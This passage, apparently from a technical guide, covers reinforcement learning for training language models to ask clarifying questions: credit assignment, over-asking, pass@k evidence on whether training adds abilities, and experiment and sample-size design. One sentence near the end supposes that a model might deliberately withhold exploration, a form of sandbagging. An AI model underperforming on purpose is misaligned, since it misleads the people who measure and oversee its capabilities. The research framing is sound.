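Assigning credit to each turn helped more. Bao and colleagues had the model write a private note before each action, stating what the task needed, what was missing and what it had tried. Their method, STAGPO, compares turns from different rollouts when their notes describe the same situation. For example, it can compare a turn where the model asks for the missing day with one where it tries to book without it. On the booking tasks with 40% of sentences hidden, success rose from 72.0% with GRPO to 76.8% with STAGPO for a 2-billion-parameter model, and from 74.8% to 81.5% for a 4-billion-parameter model, though the larger model's results come from only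 one run. Writing the notes without comparing turns didn't help.

These results are not strong evidence against realistic simulators. Suh and colleagues' finetuned simulator, which did help, changed how the user wrote, while this experiment only deleted sentences. The experiment also marked every gap, but real users don't mark what they leave out.

### Too many questions

A model's accuracy and reward can rise even when it asks too many questions. When Khebour and Krishnaswamy prompted the untrained model to ask once and then answer, it asked on every request, including the 1,701 clear ones. Its accuracy was 89.2% and its average reward was 0.684, compared with 79.2% and 0.584 when it answered immediately. The needless questions lowered its average reward by only about 0.07.

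Another prompted version asked only when the model's confidence in its best guess was below 60%. It asked no needless questions but failed to ask about 40% of the ambiguous requests, and earned a reward of 0.646. Asking every time therefore earns more than this selective policy when the penalty is 0.1 per question. The selective policy earns more once the penalty rises above about 0.17.

A model that always asks questions can also get stuck for lack of exploration. It never answers a clear request immediately, so it never receives the higher reward for doing so. The remedy is to make sure it sometimes answers immediately, for example by including such answers in the seed data.

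*LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with missing information, has useful definitions for identifying excessive questions. A question is redundant if the model has already asked it or the user has already given the information, and unnecessary if the original task states the answer. The benchmark also flags sessions with three or more questions if the questions bring too little improvement for their number.

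### What to log during a run

| Measure | Warning sign | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Ask rate, separately for ambiguous and clear requests | It falls on ambiguous requests or rises on clear ones | The reward for asking compared with answering at once |
| Number of questions, compared with the number needed | Conversations stop one question short | Credit for lucky guesses |
| Share of questions whose replies rule something out | It falls while the ask rate holds steady | Generic questions and false claims about the user |
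| Success after asking, compared with answering at once on the same requests | Asking brings no gain | Wrong simulator replies, then unused ones |
| Share of groups with equal rewards | It stays high | Whether the groups all fail or all succeed |

*RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) calls the last measure the advantage collapse frequency and found that it was 74% when a 1-billion-parameter model trained on coding problems. It helps to count groups where every rollout fails separately from groups where every rollout succeeds, because uniform failure suggests that the problems are too hard, while uniform success may only mean that the model has learned them. On clear requests, though, every rollout in a successful group may ask a needless question if the reward has no penalty for asking or if all the rollouts ask equally often.

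Measuring ask rates every 50 steps or so on a fixed set of 200 ambiguous and 200 clear requests gives each rate a standard error of at most 3.5 points. Several training runs are also necessary, because if one run in five fails, as with GRPO in the shopping test, three runs have only about a 49% chance of including a failure.

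## Testing whether a strategy was discovered

If a model almost never asked useful questions before reinforcement learning and often asks them afterwards, it seems to have discovered a strategy. That can mean three different things:

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Amplification:** a behaviour the model already sampled became common | It asked "Which year do you mean?" in 1% of conversations and now asks in 80% | A measured rate above zero before training and a higher one after |
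| **Recombination:** the model joined known pieces in a new way | It could read a table and could ask questions. Now it reads the table first and asks about the years it finds there | The starting model samples each piece but not the combination, and the trained model also combines them on unfamiliar requests |
| **New reach:** a behaviour appeared that the starting model doesn't produce in a stated number of attempts | It asked no useful questions in 16,000 conversations and now asks in most | A large sample from the starting model, and training that contained no examples of the behaviour |

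A new combination can also count as new reach if the starting model never samples it. PPP's rise from 50% to 100% on vague software requests is amplification, because the starting model already showed the behavior half the time. A trainer who only needs to amplify a behavior can do without seed examples.

### Pass@k before and after training

Researchers have argued about the same distinction in mathematics and code. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models' pass@k before and after reinforcement learning. Pass@k measures reliability when a model gets one attempt per problem, and roughly how many problems it can solve at all when it gets hundreds. A model that gained new abilities in training should outscore its starting model however many attempts both get.

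Yue and colleagues tested models from 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, code and problems with images, giving the same prompt to each starting model and its version trained with reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems when each model had 128 attempts. In another run, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. By contrast, SFT on a stronger model's reasoning raised the share of problems solved at every number of attempts.

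A model can reach a right answer through wrong reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to do so. Yue and colleagues therefore took the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved and read the solutions that reached the right answer. The starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Coding problems, where a guess will hardly ever pass all the tests, showed the same pattern. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the models' right answers.

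The choice of k matters more. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, repeated the comparison on 120 competition problems with a 4-billion-parameter model:

| Attempts per problem | Starting model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

Someone who stopped at 64 attempts would have concluded that training had extended the model's reach.

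The average can also hide changes on single problems, so a model may gain some new skills even as its average falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems a model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, while others became unsolvable. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks.

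### Skills built from smaller steps

Small improvements in single steps can look like a new ability. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, give the example of a five-step problem. If the model gets each step right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of the time. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, it solves the problem 17% of the time. They treat a problem as out of reach if the model fails it 128 times. But a model with a 0.24% success rate has a 27% chance of solving the problem in 128 attempts, and a 92% chance in 1,024. Whether the improvement counts as a new ability or as amplification of an existing one therefore depends on how many attempts the test allows.

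The best evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new strategies comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). The researchers trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters using fixed rules, such as ae → c and bc → a. Its pretraining data contained only sequences of single steps. In reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to one target letter within 256 tokens. Solving the harder problems one step at a time would exceed that limit, so the model needs shortcuts such as bae → a, which combines the two rules.

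Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. Because the rules are known, the researchers could check every step, and they found that the model relied increasingly on valid shortcuts.

They then taught a 4-billion-parameter language model to simplify logic circuits one step at a time. After GRPO, the model solved 57 of 160 circuits that were too long to solve with single steps, using 16 attempts per circuit. The starting model rarely solved any of these, even with 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used a kind of shortcut that it had never needed in training, and applied it correctly in seven of nine circuits. Training therefore extended what the model could solve within about a thousand attempts, and the model did this by recombining skills it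 already had.

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) found no such effect in a similar experiment. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned unfamiliar arithmetic through SFT and then had to solve chains of three to five linked problems. Reinforcement learning improved its performance on these chains only when the SFT data included chains of two, even though the model could solve the separate problems without them. The training problems may explain the difference. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment, 60% of them could be solved with single steps, so the model could earn rewards from the start. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used only chains of at least three, which a model that had never seen a chain may rarely have solved.

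*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar gap on chains of four string operations. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy stayed below 3%. A model first trained on such chains with SFT started at 40% to 48% and reached 50% to 61%, using half as many tokens in total.

Other results suggest that a model has to practise combining skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models learned separate mathematical skills well but mostly failed problems that needed two of them together. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models trained on the number puzzle Countdown, where every solution combines several calculations, then used familiar parts in arrangements they hadn't seen. But in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), trained models still solved almost none of the problems that needed a qualitatively different kind of solution.

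A trainer who wants a model to read a table and then ask about it should reward the whole sequence. The training set should also include some requests where the model already succeeds.

### Conversations with several turns

Yue and colleagues didn't find new abilities, but they suggested that interaction over several turns might produce them. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model that could search a small set of documents. They used 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first. With 64 attempts at each question, the starting model solved 77 and the model trained with GRPO solved 81. The trained model solved five questions that the starting model didn't, and failed one that the starting model had solved.

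That is weak evidence, because a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. A question with a 1% success rate also has only a 47% chance of being solved at least once in 64 attempts, so even two sets of 64 attempts by the same model would disagree on some questions. On mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the model gained three and lost three.

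A comparison with SFT on the same 200 training problems is more convincing. The GRPO model solved nine questions that the SFT model missed, and missed only one that the SFT model solved. The SFT model, trained to imitate expert searches, tried an average of 15 different search sequences per question, compared with 40 for the starting model. Even correct seed examples can therefore narrow a model's exploration.

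Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found a more consistent advantage. On four interactive tasks, including coding and database queries, the trained model stayed ahead of the starting model as the number of attempts grew. Its individual actions were no better on average. From the same point in a coding task, it chose the better next step only 47% of the time, but this rose to 67% after the researchers inserted a mistake. Most of its actions were also fairly likely under the starting model, but the starting model rarely combined them into a successful run.

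The advantage shrank or disappeared when the models had only a few turns. A model that relies on correcting its mistakes may do badly when it can ask only once, so a trainer should test its question asking under a tight turn limit as well as the limit used in training.

### Different words or different ideas

Replies can vary without reflecting different ideas. *BODHI* (Saha, Sharma et al., 2026) collected about 20,000 solutions to 235 competition problems, split them into steps, and had a language model group the steps that meant the same thing. It then sampled 128 continuations of each of 200 unfinished solutions from two versions of the same model. One version was trained only with SFT on a stronger model's reasoning, and the other was then also trained with reinforcement learning.

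Reinforcement learning narrowed two models' ideas as well as their wording. It reduced the number of distinct ideas per unfinished solution by about 2 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 8 for the 12-billion-parameter one.

In mazes, reinforcement learning taught the model to avoid walls but left it with fewer legal routes that it was likely to try. When the researchers blocked illegal moves, such as walking into walls, the SFT model's success rate rose from 8% to 63%, while the reinforcement learning model's rose only from 13% to 39%. Reinforcement learning also raised the model's chance of turning back at a dead end from 0.7% to 15%.

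BODHI partly supports Yue and colleagues, but it compares reinforcement learning with SFT, not with the original model. It also shows that a model can recover better while exploring less.

The equivalent for clarifying questions is to group them by what the reply would reveal. "Which year?" and "Do you want 2018 or 2019?" count as one idea, and a question about the currency counts as another.

### Does longer training add skills?

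The evidence on longer training is mixed. In Yue and colleagues' run, pass@256 fell as training went on. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model, pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training can narrow what a model can do and prolonged training can then widen it.

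*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, describes a team that cancelled a longer run after a test on 30 problems. With 64 attempts at each problem, the starting model had solved 20 and the trained model 19. A difference of one problem is almost no evidence about what longer training would do, though the result may have justified saving the money. The team had also not tried ProRL, a well-known recipe for prolonged training that uses a broad mix of tasks and periodically resets the reference model.

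Longer training also draws more samples from the model, so it might make a rare kind of question common where a shorter run failed, but this would still be amplification. To claim that a longer run taught the model something it could not do before, the trainer has to draw more samples from the starting model too.

### Practical reach in a conversation

A language model's softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so in principle the model can already ask any question. Even a program that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 150,000 would eventually write "Which year do you mean?", which is about six tokens long, but it would take around 10³¹ attempts. A useful definition of reach therefore has to include a number of attempts.

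A sensible number of conversations to sample from the starting model is the number of rollouts in the training run. If 16,000 conversations contain no useful question, the rate is probably below 0.02%, and a training run of that size would have had at most about three useful questions to reinforce. Wang and colleagues' limit of 128 attempts is too low for this purpose, because a model that asks a useful question in 2% of conversations could still ask none in 128. At that rate, 15% of groups of eight conversations would contain a useful question.

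The sampling settings can also keep a question from appearing in the samples. Yue and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which would reduce an opening's probability from 1% to about 0.05% if the only alternative were a direct answer. They also used a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 95%. If one word would otherwise start 96% of replies, no other first word can be sampled. Top-p, like temperature, should therefore match the training setting.

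Forcing a model's first words can show whether it lacks a skill or just rarely starts to use it. When Zhang and colleagues made their starting model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, its accuracy rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning. For clarifying questions, the trainer could begin the model's reply with "Before I answer, which" and let the model continue. If the model completes a useful question and then uses the user's answer, it already had the skill, and training only had to make the opening more common.

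Choosing when to ask is harder. Zhang and colleagues also inserted "Wait", a word the trained model often used before checking its work, at points chosen by a fixed rule, and accuracy fell to 4.5%. The forced opening should therefore also be tested on clear requests, where a model that can ask questions but can't tell when they are needed will ask anyway.

A model might also withhold exploration deliberately, so a missing behaviour does not prove that it is unable to produce it.

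After training with strategy-guided exploration, a model solved more of its training problems in one attempt than the starting model had solved in 2,048. Some of the problems it solved were therefore ones the starting model had not solved in that many attempts, though the trained model had practised on those same problems. A claim of discovery should state the number of attempts, because the starting model might have solved these problems with more.

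### An experiment that would settle a case

No published comparison separates all the ways in which seed examples might help. Four starting points would do it, each tested with and without reinforcement learning. As in the seed recipe, the SFT conversations about the carryforward can be identical except for one message:

| Starting point | The model's first message in the SFT data | What to learn from it after reinforcement learning |
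|---|---|---|
| No SFT | None | Whether the model comes to ask unaided |
| SFT without questions | "I'm looking at the table now." | Compared with no SFT, whether practice with the format and dialogue helps |
| SFT with questions | "Which year do you mean?" | Compared with SFT without questions, whether the injected questions help |
| SFT with uninformative questions | "Shall I go ahead?" | Compared with useful questions, whether their content matters |

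In all three SFT sets, the user then gives the year and the model answers correctly. During reinforcement learning, the simulated user volunteers nothing, so the model gets the year only by asking a useful question.

All four runs with reinforcement learning should use the same total compute, including the compute used to write and test the seeds. If the seeds take as much compute as 3,000 rollouts, the run without SFT should get 3,000 extra rollouts. The arms without reinforcement learning can use a similar amount of compute for sampling. Sampling 16,000 conversations from each starting model would show which strategies it can practically reach by sampling alone.

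If the model without SFT asks no useful questions in those 16,000 conversations but asks them in half of the conversations after training, that is good evidence that it learned a new strategy. If it asks them in 0.5% of conversations at the start and later catches up with the seeded model, seeding only saved time. If it never catches up, the trainer should check the rewards of any rollouts in which it asked useful questions before concluding that poor exploration was the cause.

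The arm whose examples include useful questions can't show that a model discovered how to ask questions, because the examples supplied that strategy. It can still show that the model discovered something else, such as when to ask, or how to ask about a kind of missing fact that the examples left out.

Each arm also needs several complete runs, including the SFT, with different random seeds. With three runs each, all the seeded runs would finish above or all below the unseeded ones 10% of the time by chance. With four runs each, that falls to 3%, and with five to 0.8%. Four is therefore the minimum for a test that uses only the order of the results and the usual 5% threshold. Five runs in each of eight arms come to 640,000 conversations, which is a lot for a large model but feasible for a small one.

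### How many conversations to test

Suppose one model asks in 1% of conversations and another in 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, each model needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

conversations. The 1.96 sets the 5% level and the 0.84 sets the 80% chance. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.02, the square is 7.84, the bracket is 0.0295 and the divisor is 0.0001, which gives about 2,300 conversations per model, or 4,600 in total.

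| Ask rates to tell apart | Conversations per model | Expected conversations with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 20 and 40 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 23 and 46 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 24 and 47 |

When testing whether one model asks questions more often than another, the number of questions matters more than the number of conversations. Detecting a doubling in the rate takes roughly 20 questions from one model and 40 from the other, whether questions are rare or common.

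The formula assumes that conversations are independent, but eight conversations about the same request are not. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the trainer needs 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7 times as many conversations, or about 3,900 across 490 requests. Even that many conversations with one trained model don't measure how much another training run would differ.

### Checks beyond the ask rate

A higher ask rate doesn't show that the model has learned when to ask, so the trainer should also compare the model's selectivity before and after training. The test set needs clear requests that look like the ambiguous ones, such as the same carryforward question about a table with a single year.

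Testing in other domains shows how general the strategy is. A model trained on financial tables could be tested on shopping requests, travel bookings and mathematics problems with a missing premise. Q-priming carried over from complete mathematics problems to incomplete ones. The starting model should be given the same tests, since it may already ask more questions in one domain than in another.

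To catch overfitting to the training simulator, the trainer should also test the model with a second simulator that sometimes misunderstands, refuses to answer or says it doesn't know. A model that has learned to find out what it needs will rephrase the question or state its assumption, while one that has learned a fixed opening may carry on as if it had received an answer.

Testing with real people is the hardest and most expensive option. The table suggests that telling a 10% rate from a 20% rate takes about 200 conversations per model, which is affordable, but telling 1% from 2% would take too many for most studies. Randomly assigning participants to the trained or the starting model, without telling them which one they have, keeps their expectations from affecting the result. Participants should also bring their own tasks. If the researchers write the requests, they decide what information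 is missing from them, and participants may answer the model's question more patiently than someone who just wants last year's figure.
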